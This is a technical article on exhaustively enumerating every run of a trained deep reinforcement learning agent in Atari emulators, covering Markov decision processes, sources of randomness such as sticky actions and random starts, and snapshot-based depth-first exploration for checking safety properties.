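# Exhaustive exploration of deep reinforcement learning agents in emulated environments

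## Agents, emulators and the idea of checking every run

Exhaustive exploration tests a trained game-playing agent by running every game the agent could play. Ordinary testing runs some games and reports an average. Running all of them is feasible only if the game is software that always reacts to the same input in the same way, the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the tester knows every random event that can still interfere. The agent and the game then behave like a single program. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, introduced model checking, a method for checking some programs completely.

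The agents are trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) ran such a check on agents that play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They describe their method as the first exact one for analysing the safety of such agents on Atari games. The agents they tested are now old, but the method does not depend on which network chooses the actions.

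### States, policies and traces

The Atari game Freeway is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. The player steers a chicken across lanes of rush-hour traffic and earns a point each time it reaches the top of the screen, according to the *Freeway* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari software that researchers use. The only actions that matter are moving up, moving down and doing nothing.

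Researchers usually describe a game like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set S of states, a starting state s₀, a set A of actions, a transition function P and a reward R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the game moves to state s′ when the player takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends on no state before the current one, so a state of Freeway has to include the positions of the chicken and every car, and any internal counters. In a deterministic game, P is always 0 or 1, so each combination of state and action has exactly one successor.

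The player sees only a picture of the game's state. A single frame of Freeway shows where the cars are but not how fast they are moving. Formally, the game is a partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of receiving each one. Giacobbe and colleagues convert it back into an ordinary MDP by treating the whole history of pictures and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, as the state. The resulting MDP is very large but finite. In practice, agents usually use less of the history. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* include frame stacking, which gives the network several recent pictures at once, in the standard preprocessing for Atari. In both cases, the agent's next action depends partly on what it remembers, so a tester must track that memory to predict a run exactly.

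A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action. Training adjusts the network to try to maximise the policy's expected discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much later rewards count. The trained network typically gives each available action a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. This makes the policy deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same action. Some networks instead produce probabilities, and the agent draws an action at random according to them. A tester can make such an agent deterministic by always taking the most likely action, though strictly speaking this creates a different agent.

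Running a policy in a game produces a trace, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions from the start of a run to its end or to a cut-off. A state is reachable if it lies on at least one trace that can occur. Reachability depends on the policy as well as the game. A careless Freeway player will certainly walk the chicken under a car, and the interesting question is whether the agent being checked ever does.

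A safety property makes that question precise. The tester writes a labelling function, which is code that marks each state as safe or unsafe, and the property holds if no reachable state is marked unsafe. Logicians call such a property an invariant because it stays true throughout every run. For Freeway, Giacobbe and colleagues use the property "duck avoids cars", although the bird in the game is a chicken. The unsafe states are those in which a car hits the bird. They illustrate the property with one moment when the bird can safely move up or down and another when moving up would take it into a car.

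The property is separate from the score. Freeway awards points for crossings, so an agent could in principle score well despite occasional hits if it crosses quickly enough. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports that in Tennis, a baseline that did nothing scored better than the learning agents, because it never served and so never lost a point. Such an agent would satisfy many safety properties without any skill, because these properties require only that certain things never happen.

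### The Arcade Learning Environment and Stella

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, as a common test bed for general-purpose agents. It is a software layer around Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600. An emulator reproduces a console in software, so the original game code runs on a modern computer. ALE passes joystick inputs to Stella, returns the picture, and works out the score and whether the game is over.

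The console's hardware is very limited by modern standards. Bellemare and colleagues report that it has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, with the game code on a cartridge that typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which gives nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed, for a total of 18 actions. The emulator produces 60 frames a second in real time and could produce up to 6,000 on 2012 hardware. At that speed, five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, took about three seconds.

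Giacobbe and colleagues define the full state of the game as the contents of the 128 bytes of memory plus a set of registers and timers. The console has no separate screen memory, so this state determines the picture. The 128 bytes hold 1,024 bits, so memory alone has 2¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10³⁰⁸, conceivable states, far too many to visit. Almost all of them never come up in play, however, and a checker needs to visit only the ones that do.

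ALE's save-state command stores the memory, registers and address counters, and its restore-state command returns the game to exactly that state. Bellemare and colleagues included both commands so that researchers could study planning, using the emulator as a perfect model of what each action leads to. The commands are just as useful for checking, because a tester can return to any saved state (a snapshot) and try a different continuation.

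Some runs never end unless they are cut off. ALE lets the user stop an episode after a set number of frames, and Bellemare and colleagues mention Tennis as a game that needs this, since an agent could go on indefinitely without serving. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists several other games, including Breakout, that stay frozen until the player presses a button. A deterministic agent that looks only at recent frames could get stuck there permanently, because it would keep choosing the same action while the picture stayed the same.

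The same page describes the Atari games as "entirely deterministic", so much so that an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen. ALE therefore offers ways to add randomness deliberately, such as occasionally repeating the previous action. According to the release notes, version 0.7.0, released in September 2021, also fixed a source of unintended randomness in how ALE initialised its random-number generator, and only then did the maintainers declare the software "fully deterministic". The Atari study came out before that. Anyone repeating this kind of work should check that their version is deterministic by running the same inputs twice and comparing the results.

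### Explicit-state and symbolic checking

Model checking determines whether any behaviour of a system breaks a given requirement. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as comparing the set of possible behaviours with the set of invalid ones. If the sets overlap, the checker returns "no" and an error trace, which is a concrete run that contains the violation. A tester can replay that run to see what went wrong.

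Checking an invariant means searching a graph in which each state is a node and an arrow leads from each state to every state that can come next. The targets of the search are the unsafe states. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) uses this view to connect model checking with planning, where the search is for a path to a goal. The invariant holds if no path leads to an unsafe state.

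Explicit-state checking carries out this search one concrete state at a time. The checker labels the initial state, computes its successors, labels those, and continues from each. It keeps the states it has seen in a table so that it does not explore the same one twice. The search ends when it finds an unsafe state or has no new states left. As *Control Explicit---Data Symbolic Model Checking* (2013) sets out, the checker needs only two functions from the system, one that returns the initial state and another that returns the successors of any given state.

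Resetting the game in an emulator gives the initial state. To find a successor, the tester restores a snapshot, sends an input, lets the emulator run for a frame and saves the result. The tester doesn't need to understand how the game computes the movement of a car. The neural network needs no analysis either, because the tester only runs it. A larger network takes more computing time but requires no extra mathematics.

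Checking software by executing it was an established idea well before anyone tried it on Atari agents. In *Software model checking*, Reid outlines a 2009 survey by Jhala and Majumdar and includes "execution-based tools" such as VeriSoft and JavaPathFinder among its topics.

Symbolic verification instead stores a whole set of states as one logical formula and moves the entire set forward in a single step. If a car in Freeway advances by v pixels per frame, the equation x′ = x + v covers every starting position at once, while an explicit checker would have to run each position separately. *A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) credits symbolic methods based on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, with scaling much better than listing states one by one, though the diagrams can themselves grow extremely large. Researchers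 have also applied symbolic methods to neural networks. But these methods need such an equation for everything in the game that affects the property, and Stella does not provide any. It takes one concrete state and produces the next, and the rules of Freeway are somewhere in a few kilobytes of machine code. Giacobbe and colleagues chose explicit-state checking for this reason.

Someone could write the equations by hand. JAXAtari, a collection of Atari games rewritten as readable code, has a version of Freeway with named variables for the chicken, the ten cars and the pause after a collision, which is much closer to what a symbolic tool could use. But any proof would then be about the rewritten game. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* states that, in general, a guarantee from model checking covers the real system only if that system behaves as its model does. Running the emulator avoids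 most of this problem, because the tester checks the same software that the agent plays on. A claim about a physical Atari console would still depend on how faithfully Stella emulates it.

Explicit checking has to visit every state individually. It gives full coverage when the search finishes, as *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022) points out, but the number of states often grows so fast that the search never finishes. Computer scientists call this the state-space explosion, and at first it seems to make exhaustive checking of Atari games hopeless.

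### What changes once the policy is fixed

A tester who wants to know what could happen in a game, whoever is playing, has to consider 18 actions at every frame, each of which may lead to a different outcome. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead, at 60 frames a second, would take 18⁶⁰ simulation steps, or about 10⁷⁵. Restricting Freeway to its three useful inputs still leaves 3⁶⁰ sequences, around 4 × 10²⁸. In their own experiments, they let a search program choose an action every five frames and gave it up to 100,000 simulation steps per frame. It could search about a third of a second ahead. That is only four decisions, but with 18 options each, they already make about 105,000 sequences.

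A trained agent with a deterministic policy picks one action in each state. It never takes the other 17 actions from that state, so the checker can ignore them and everything that would follow from them. One second of play takes 60 frames of emulation plus the time the network needs to choose actions. Formally, setting the action to π(s) turns the transition probability P(s, a, s′) into P(s, π(s), s′), which leaves no free choice. If the game is also deterministic, every state has a single successor and the tree of possible games is a single path.

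A tester can easily check that line by running the game to its end or cut-off and labeling each state along the way. The tester can safely stop early if the full state, including the agent's memory, ever repeats exactly, because the run will then only revisit states already labeled.

Random events are now the only source of branching. In the main experiment of Giacobbe and colleagues, the only randomness was the number of idle frames before the agent took over. They used 30 different starts, which gives 30 runs to check. Their conference poster gives the whole procedure as one instruction: run the game with the policy for every possible number of idle frames. They note that this visits every reachable state. With five-minute episodes, the total is at most about 540,000 frames, or a minute and a half of emulation at the speed Bellemare and colleagues reported, excluding the network's computing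 time. If random events can also occur during play, the tree branches again, but on random outcomes instead of joystick positions.

This saving makes the answer less general, since it applies to only one agent. If the developers train that agent further, even slightly, it may choose differently in some early frame and reach states that no earlier run visited, so the tester has to start again. A violation also applies only to that agent and does not show that the game made it unavoidable. When a car hits the chicken on one of the 30 lines, a better choice a few frames earlier might have prevented the collision, but the checker did not explore that alternative.

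## Where randomness enters a deterministic emulator

When the policy is fixed, the number of runs a tester has to check depends only on random events. On Atari, most of these events were added to stop agents from succeeding by memorisation.

### Memorised games

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, built to show how far memorising can go. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screen images it has been through, along with the rewards that followed. In a deterministic game, trying a sequence once shows exactly what reward it earns, so the Brute replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

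After 50 million frames of training, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, while DQN, a deep-learning agent from 2015, averaged 3,501. In Space Invaders the Brute scored 1,432 and DQN 673. The Brute did worse than DQN in the other three games compared, including Freeway, where it made about one crossing and DQN made 32. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

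They then repeated the experiment with a 25% chance on each frame that the game would execute the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders. DQN scored 3,123 and 687, close to its earlier results.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, had already compared several ways of adding randomness. They tested two evolved agents, one trained on deterministic games and known to memorise, the other trained with a 0.5% chance of a random action. Idling for a random 0 to 499 frames at the start changed the memorising agent's score in all 61 games except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But the random starts also hurt the second agent considerably. Randomly repeating actions throughout the game hurt the memorising agent as much as random actions did, but had very little effect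 on the second agent.

Machado and colleagues recommended this kind of repetition, which they call sticky actions, as the standard. One of their objections to random starts was that the game remains deterministic once play begins, so Brute-like methods still do well. A tester who wants to check every run prefers random starts, because they add only a fixed number of runs, whereas randomness during play keeps creating branch points (moments when a run can continue in more than one way) until the game ends.

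### Randomness at the start of a run

Some apparent randomness in Atari games causes no branching. Hausknecht and Stone explain that programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a simple circuit or routine that turns one number into the next in a scrambled order. The starting number was fixed in the cartridge, but the game advanced the register once per frame, even on the title screen, so a human player's delay before starting determined where in the order the game began. River Raid used randomness to make enemy movements less predictable. For a checker, the register is part of the game's state, and the same state always produces the same enemies.

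The console's initial memory is a source of variation. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, Stella fills it with random values, using a seed derived from the system clock. Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare (2017) write in *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* that the default seed is 0, which ALE replaces with the current time. A tester who sets any other seed gets the same initial memory every time. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env* gives ALE a 32-bit seed, which allows up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, roughly equally likely values. Many of them may lead to the same game, for instance if the game clears its memory before play. The Atari study defines all its starting states from a single state s₀, so its count of 30 runs assumes one initial memory.

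Researchers call the idle frames before the agent takes over "no-ops". If their number is uniform between 0 and k, there are k + 1 outcomes, each with probability 1/(k + 1). Giacobbe and colleagues give two ranges that differ by one. Their general account of Atari randomness and their conference poster give 0 to 30, which makes 31 starts with a probability of about 3.2% each. For their experiments, they define the starting states as those reached after i idle frames with i < 30, which gives 0 to 29 idle frames, or 30 runs. A complete check of the range 0 to 30 needs one more run, which could contain the only violation.

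The range of possible no-op counts still matters in current software. The standard preprocessing in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has a default maximum of 30 no-ops. A tester should also check whether the number drawn can be zero.

Different numbers of idle frames do not always produce different games. Machado and colleagues state that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, while Hausknecht and Stone found that scores changed in all 61 games ALE then supported except Pitfall. Hausknecht and Stone's older experiment used much longer delays, which might explain the disagreement. For any particular game, the tester can compare the full states at the moment the agent takes over and do only one run for those that are identical.

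With human starts, the agent begins at a point that a person reached in play. The experimenter saves k such points and the software picks one. The run therefore branches once, into k outcomes, each with probability 1/k if the choice is uniform. An exhaustive check covers only those k positions. Machado and colleagues point out that the choice of starting point can also distort scores. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that starts late in the game can no longer earn them all.

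### Random frame skip

Most agents use frame skip, which repeats each chosen action for several frames. If the number of frames is fixed, frame skip adds no branches. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used library of test environments, introduced a version in which the number is random. That version branches at every decision, even when the agent keeps choosing the same action, because the number of frames before the agent next sees the screen can vary.

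Gym repeats each action for 2, 3 or 4 frames, each with probability 1/3. Its setting is (2, 5), and the Farama Foundation, which now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, documents that the lower number is included and the upper one excluded. Accordingly, the wrapper code draws an integer below the upper bound and sends the action to ALE exactly that many times. Giacobbe and colleagues instead give the range as 3, 4 or 5 frames with equal probability, perhaps because they counted the skipped frames in addition to the first one.

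Both ranges give three outcomes, so an estimate of the number of traces would be the same. But a tester using 3 to 5 would check runs that Gym never produces and miss every run in which some action lasts two frames. The error does not affect the study's main results, because those experiments varied only the number of no-ops.

### Sticky actions, worked exactly

With sticky actions, the number of outcomes depends on when the software makes its random draw. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* state that, with probability 0.25 by default, ALE repeats the previously executed action "during the next frame". The software therefore makes a draw for each frame, even with frame skip, so an action that lasts four frames involves four draws.

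Suppose the chicken in Freeway is moving down and the agent now chooses up. On the first frame, up takes effect with probability 0.75. Otherwise the chicken keeps moving down and ALE draws again on the next frame. Once up has taken effect, it becomes the previous action as well, so further repeats change nothing. Four draws have 16 possible results, but they produce only five different sequences of executed actions:

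| When "up" takes effect | Actions executed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | up, up, up, up | 0.75 |
| Frame 2 | down, up, up, up | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| Frame 3 | down, down, up, up | 0.25² × 0.75 ≈ 0.0469 |
| Frame 4 | down, down, down, up | 0.25³ × 0.75 ≈ 0.0117 |
| Not at all | down, down, down, down | 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.0039 |

If the repeat probability is ς and each action lasts n frames, the previous action continues for exactly k < n frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς) and for all n frames with probability ςⁿ, so there are n + 1 possible outcomes. Machado and colleagues print the formula as (1 − ς)ᵏς, with ς and 1 − ς swapped. At ς = 0.25, their formula would give a new action a 25% chance of taking effect immediately, but their definition makes it 75%.

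If the agent chooses the action that the game is already executing, there is only one outcome. That action is not always the last one the agent chose. In the bottom row of the table, the agent chose up but the chicken kept moving down. If the agent chooses up again at its next decision, all five outcomes are possible again. If it chooses down instead, there is only one outcome, and the game never executes the earlier "up". The last executed action is therefore part of the full state.

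A five-minute episode contains 4,500 four-frame decisions. If an agent changes its action at a fifth of them, and each change has a 1 in 256 chance of being delayed for all four frames, the agent would lose a choice completely three or four times in an average episode.

Giacobbe and colleagues observe that, in theory, sticky actions can repeat an old action any number of times, while random frame skip has a fixed maximum. Enumeration is still possible because each decision has at most five outcomes and an episode with a frame limit has finitely many decisions. A very long delay is a run in which the least likely outcome occurs several times in a row.

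Gymnasium also has a general-purpose sticky-action wrapper that works differently. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows that the wrapper repeats an action for whole steps, and that the number of steps can be random. If a step lasts four frames and a repeat lasts one step, a changed action has only two possible outcomes, running for all four frames or for none. A tester can't count an environment's branches knowing only that it "has sticky actions".

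### What current defaults require

The defaults have changed several times. The table lists the settings that the Farama Foundation documents and the number of possible outcomes of a single decision under each, excluding randomness at the start.

| Environment | Frames per action | Repeat probability | Outcomes, changed action | Outcomes, unchanged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older v0 | 2, 3 or 4, random | 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
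| Older v4 | 2, 3 or 4, random | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ALE v5 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 |

The first row has 12 outcomes because a changed action has three outcomes if it lasts two frames, four if it lasts three and five if it lasts four. According to the version history on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, version 5 brought sticky actions back and dropped random frame skip. ALE now registers only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 environments by name, though users can recreate the others by setting the parameters.

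Enumerating the starts is therefore not exhaustive on a v5 environment with default settings. Each start leads to a tree of possible runs, which can split five ways whenever the agent changes its action. Following one path from each of 31 starts checks only 31 runs, while the number of possible runs multiplies throughout the episode. The study's enumeration was complete only for games with random starts and no randomness during play.

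A tester can restore the single lines by setting the repeat probability to 0, but the result then applies to a game without sticky actions, in which the agent may behave quite differently. The Farama Foundation warns that a repeat probability of 0.25 can lower an agent's performance, and asks users to check this parameter before comparing training results.

An environment's name does not reliably indicate its settings. An older version of the Farama Foundation's *Atari* page lists a frame skip of 5 for v5, which would give a changed action six possible outcomes. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a newer interface that runs many games at once, with a default repeat probability of 0 and up to 30 no-ops. In EnvPool, another package for running games in parallel, the Atari tasks are named "v5" but use the NoFrameskip-v4 settings by default. Both sets of defaults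 are closer to the settings Giacobbe and colleagues checked than those of the official v5 environments are.

### Randomness from outside the emulator

The agent is also random if it samples its actions from a probability distribution. The softmax, the usual formula for producing that distribution, never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so every available action is possible at every decision. In Pong, which has six actions by default, each decision has six outcomes. With all 18 actions and the v5 settings, there are 69 different four-frame sequences: four for each of the 17 actions that differ from the previous one, plus one in which the previous action continues throughout. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid the branching caused by random action choices by treating every agent as deterministic.

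The way researchers test a deterministic network can also make its policy random. Under ε-greedy selection, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. Machado and colleagues report that many published scores come from agents tested this way, and Hausknecht and Stone cite 0.05 as a value in use. At that value, an agent with six actions takes its preferred one with a probability of about 0.958 and each of the others with a probability of about 0.008. If a tester drops the unlikely actions to save time, the exploration no longer covers every possible run.

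Small numerical differences are harder to enumerate. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors may vary that order between runs. This usually has no effect on play, because the agent's preferred action outscores the others by much more than the rounding error. But if two actions have almost equal scores, the difference can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the game. The probability of this is unknown, and the tester may not notice it.

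Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations For Reproducibility In Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a fully deterministic implementation and then reintroduced sources of nondeterminism one at a time. They found that a single source could substantially change an agent's performance, but they didn't measure how often rounding changes an individual decision. A tester can run the network with deterministic arithmetic on one machine and record the gap between the scores of the top two actions at each decision. Where the gap is smaller than the possible rounding error, the tester can treat the decision as a branch point and follow both actions.

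Timing also introduces randomness in systems that don't wait for the agent. Machado and colleagues mention Minecraft, StarCraft and robots, where communication delays are unpredictable and results vary between machines. ALE advances only when it receives an action, so a slow network doesn't change the game. In a system that keeps running, a tester would need a finite list of possible delays before exploring every outcome.

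### Random variants of the games themselves

Sticky actions disturb only the controls. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue in *STORI* that an agent that copes with them may still fail under other kinds of uncertainty. They built random variants of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist and proposed a taxonomy of five types: corrupted actions, random events in the game, rules that change over time, observations that the agent must learn to interpret, and missing information. The taxonomy is meant for training and comparing agents, and its types don't correspond exactly to branch points.

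Corrupted actions cause branching at every decision. In Breakout, the software replaces the agent's choice with a random action 30% of the time. If the random draw can return the original choice, that choice has a probability of 0.775 and each of the other three actions has a probability of 0.075. Barsainyan and colleagues also place sticky actions in this category, but these can only replace the agent's choice with the previous action, so each decision has at most two branches.

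Random events in the game depend more on what the agent does. In the Breakout variant, a block has a 25% chance of surviving when the ball hits it, so the run branches in two only at hits, and an agent that hits more blocks creates more branch points. In Boxing, the two fighters swap colours with probability 0.001, which produces six or seven swaps in a two-minute round. That rate is consistent with one draw per frame, since two minutes contain 7,200 frames, so every frame would have two possible outcomes.

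Rules that change over time don't always cause branching. One Breakout variant hides the ball in part of the screen from step 300 onwards. The change comes at the same step in every run, so the tester only needs to include the step counter in the full state. Ordinary Atari play belongs to STORI's fourth type of stochasticity because the agent has to work from pictures. A checker has nothing extra to enumerate in this case, since the emulator's state determines the picture.

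Hiding information from the agent can add branches if it is done at random. Hiding the score in Boxing for the whole game adds none. Another variant hides the opponent at random 70% of the time, so the agent may see either of two pictures of the same situation and respond differently to each. In one version of Breakout, the agent sees only a randomly placed circle of the screen on each frame, so there can be as many outcomes as there are positions for the circle. The emulator's state is identical on all those branches at first, so a tester who compares only that state would wrongly merge them.

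## How every trace is enumerated

Once a tester has a complete list of random events and their possible outcomes, enumerating the traces is routine. If chance acts only before the agent takes over, a short loop covers every trace. If chance also acts during play, the program has to return to each branch point and try the remaining outcomes.

### Random starts

If only the starting state is random, the program plays one game from each possible starting state. Giacobbe and colleagues write the set of these states as I = {sᵢ | i < v}, where sᵢ₊₁ follows sᵢ after one idle frame and v is 30 in their experiments. Each game ends in a terminating state, which always counts as safe and has no transitions to other states.

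```
s ← reset()                         (fixed seed)
repeat v times:
    start ← save(s)
    check label(s)
    while s is not terminal:
        s ← step(s, π(s))
        check label(s)
    s ← step(restore(start), no-op)
```

In this pseudocode, s is the full state, including the agent's memory, and π(s) is the action the agent chooses in state s. Idling for one frame in one starting state leads to the next, so the program saves each starting state, plays the game from there to the end, then restores the saved state and idles for one frame.

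Snapshots save very little computation. Repeating the no-ops from the beginning for each of the 30 starts would take 0 + 1 + … + 29 = 435 frames, compared with up to 540,000 frames of play. A tester could just as well run 30 ordinary episodes and set the number of no-ops by hand. For each start, Giacobbe and colleagues recorded whether the run reached an unsafe state, after how many steps, and the total reward.

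The checking program must also initialize the agent's frame stack the way the usual software does, for example by filling it with copies of the first frame. Otherwise the agent may open with an action it would never choose in normal play.

### Random events during play

When random events occur during play, the traces form a tree. A depth-first program follows one branch to its end, returns to the most recent branch point with an untried outcome, and continues from there.

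```
explore(s, q):
    check label(s)
    if s is terminal: record the trace with probability q; return
    a ← π(s)
    here ← save(s)
    for each outcome e, with probability p:
        s′ ← step(restore(here), a, e)
        explore(s′, q × p)
```

The number q is the probability of the trace so far. For each of the v equally likely starting states sᵢ, the program calls explore(sᵢ, 1/v). A tester who only wants to know whether the property holds can stop the search at the first unsafe state. To find the probability of a violation, the program ends each trace at its first unsafe state and adds up the values of q at those states. It can end the trace there because nothing later can undo the violation.

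For example, an agent is running towards a pit and has two frames left in which to start a jump. It chooses "jump" in both, but the game has sticky actions, so each frame has a 0.25 chance of repeating the old action, "run".

The program saves the state before the first frame and lets the jump go through. The agent clears the pit, and this trace has probability 3/4. "Jump" is now the previous action, so a repeat in the second frame would change nothing and the trace does not branch again. The program then restores the saved state and forces a repeat of "run", which has probability 1/4. The agent runs for one more frame and reaches a second branch point. If the jump starts now, the agent still clears the pit, with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the game repeats "run" again, the agent falls, with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

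There are three traces, and their probabilities add to 12/16 + 3/16 + 1/16 = 1. The exact failure probability is 1/16, or 6.25%. A sum below 1 would have meant the program had missed an outcome.

To force an outcome, the tester has to turn off the game software's random draw and supply the result directly. In ALE, this means setting the repeat probability to 0 and sending, frame by frame, the actions that a draw would have produced. For a four-frame action, the possible sequences are the five worked out earlier.

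Leaving the random draw to ALE would not work with either kind of snapshot. If the snapshot includes the state of the random-number generator, every restore produces the same numbers and the program follows the same branch. If it leaves the generator out, every restore produces a new draw, so the program is again sampling branches instead of enumerating them.

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, deliberately use the first kind. Their training method returns to states the agent has visited and plays new continuations from them, in search of rare high-scoring games. The restored game continues with the saved random numbers, and the continuations differ because the agent samples new actions. A deterministic agent would play the same continuation every time.

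Depth-first search needs little storage because the program keeps snapshots only for branch points on the current trace. For a five-minute episode in which each action lasts four frames, 4,500 snapshots are enough. A breadth-first program, which advances all traces together, would need a snapshot for every unfinished trace.

### Restoring and replaying

A tester can also return to a branch point without a snapshot by resetting the game with the same seed and replaying the same inputs. This takes almost no storage and works with any deterministic software that accepts recorded inputs.

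The drawback of replay is repeated work. Twenty decisions with two outcomes each give 2²⁰, or about a million, traces. With snapshots, the program plays each stretch between branch points once, or about 2.1 million stretches. With replay, it plays all 20 stretches for every trace, or about 21 million. The difference is larger when branch points come late. Trying a second outcome in the last second of a five-minute game takes 60 frames from a snapshot and 18,000 from the start. Because the inputs are already known, the replayed part doesn't need the network unless the agent has a memory that only the network can rebuild.

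Replaying a trace from the reset is more reliable than restoring a snapshot, because it also rebuilds parts of the state that nobody thought to save. A sensible compromise is to explore with snapshots and then replay some traces from the start, including any that contain a violation. If a replayed trace differs from the original, something is missing from the snapshot. The Farama Foundation's wrapper code reports the number of lives and the frame number at each step, which allows a quick first comparison. Replay can still go wrong if something survives a reset, such as a random number generator that the software does not reseed.

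### What a full state must contain

ALE's basic save command stores the state of the console, which is enough to resume the game. But the agent's next action also depends on software outside the console. Lu and colleagues give an unusually complete list of what they save for Atari. The right-hand column adds what each item affects.

| Saved item | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Emulator state | The next frame, for any given input |
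| Sticky-action generator | Whether ALE repeats the previous action |
| Frame stack | The pictures from which the agent chooses its action |
| Max-pooling buffers | The next picture the agent receives |
| Life-loss records | Whether losing a life ends the episode |
| Step counter | When the time limit ends the episode |
| Episode statistics | The reported score and length only |
| Generator for no-ops | The number of idle frames after the next reset |

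Max-pooling combines two successive frames by keeping the higher value of each pixel. Researchers use it because some Atari games draw certain objects only in every other frame. The buffers hold the frames that go into the next combined picture.

Lu and colleagues don't list the last executed action separately, but with sticky actions it is part of the full state, so a tester should make sure the snapshot includes it. Suppose the snapshot omits it in the pit example. The program first follows the trace in which the jump starts immediately, and the software stores "jump" as the last action. The program then restores the agent's position in front of the pit, but "jump" remains the last action. When the program forces a repeat, the agent jumps instead of running on. Both branches clear the pit, their probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 add up to 1, and the program reports a failure probability of 0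 instead of 1/16. Replaying the second trace from the start would expose the mistake, because the agent would run on.

An incomplete snapshot can also produce false alarms. Suppose the program restores a game of Freeway without restoring the frame stack. The agent then sees one frame from the current state and three from the branch the program just left. Cars seem to leap across the screen, and the agent may choose an action it would never choose in a real game. The program then explores an impossible trace and may miss the one the agent would actually produce.

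A snapshot can easily miss part of the state. According to Shimmy's *Atari Environments*, the documentation of a package that connects ALE to Gymnasium, the software has two random-number generators, one in ALE and one in the wrapper for random frame skip. A snapshot of the emulator alone would leave out the second. According to NelsonAU's *Fork of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE)*, a modified copy of ALE, a complete state also needs the positions of the paddles, the rotating knobs that some Atari games use. The fork adds access to these positions. Anyone enumerating a paddle game should check whether their snapshots include them.

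Outside Atari, there can be more to save. For robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, Lu and colleagues also save the running statistics that the software uses to rescale observations, because otherwise two robots in the same pose could give the agent different inputs.

The labelling function may need its own memory. Giacobbe and colleagues detect a lost life by comparing the life counter with its value in the previous state. The full state should therefore also include that previous value, or the program may attach the wrong label after a restore.

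### Merging traces

If two traces reach the same full state, everything that can happen afterwards is the same for both, with the same probabilities, so the program needs to explore it only once. When a trace reaches a full state already in the table of visited states, the program adds a link to the existing entry, which turns the tree into a graph, and goes back to the previous branch point.

The saving can be large. Suppose a random event sends a run along one of two paths that meet again one step later, and this happens 20 times in a row. There are then about a million traces but only 61 states, the first one and three more for each event.

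Bellemare and colleagues used a limited form of merging in their planning experiments. Many Atari actions have no effect at a given moment, such as pressing the fire button in Beam Rider when a shot is already in the air. After trying every action from a state, they compared the resulting emulator states and kept only one action from each group that led to the same state, which allowed a deeper search. Comparing emulator states was enough because their planner did not use a trained network with a memory. A tester checking an agent with a memory has to compare that memory too.

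Merging changes how the program calculates probabilities. In the tree, it multiplies them on the way down. In a graph, a second trace may arrive at a state that the program has already explored, and the extra probability would never reach the states below. It is simpler to work backwards. Let P(s, s′) be the total probability of all outcomes that lead from s to s′, and let x(s) be the probability of a violation from s onwards. Then x(s) is 1 if s is unsafe, 0 if the run has ended safely, and otherwise

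x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. In the pit example, the state after one repeated "run" has x = 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. The state before the first frame has x = 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, the same answer as before.

A graph with these probabilities is a discrete-time Markov chain, meaning that the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. Researchers call it the chain induced by the policy.

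If the full state includes a step counter, no trace can return to an earlier state, and one backward pass is enough. Without a counter, the chain may contain loops, such as when an agent waits forever for a game to start. The program must then solve the equations for all the states together and take the smallest non-negative solution, which gives probability 0 to any loop that cannot lead to an unsafe state.

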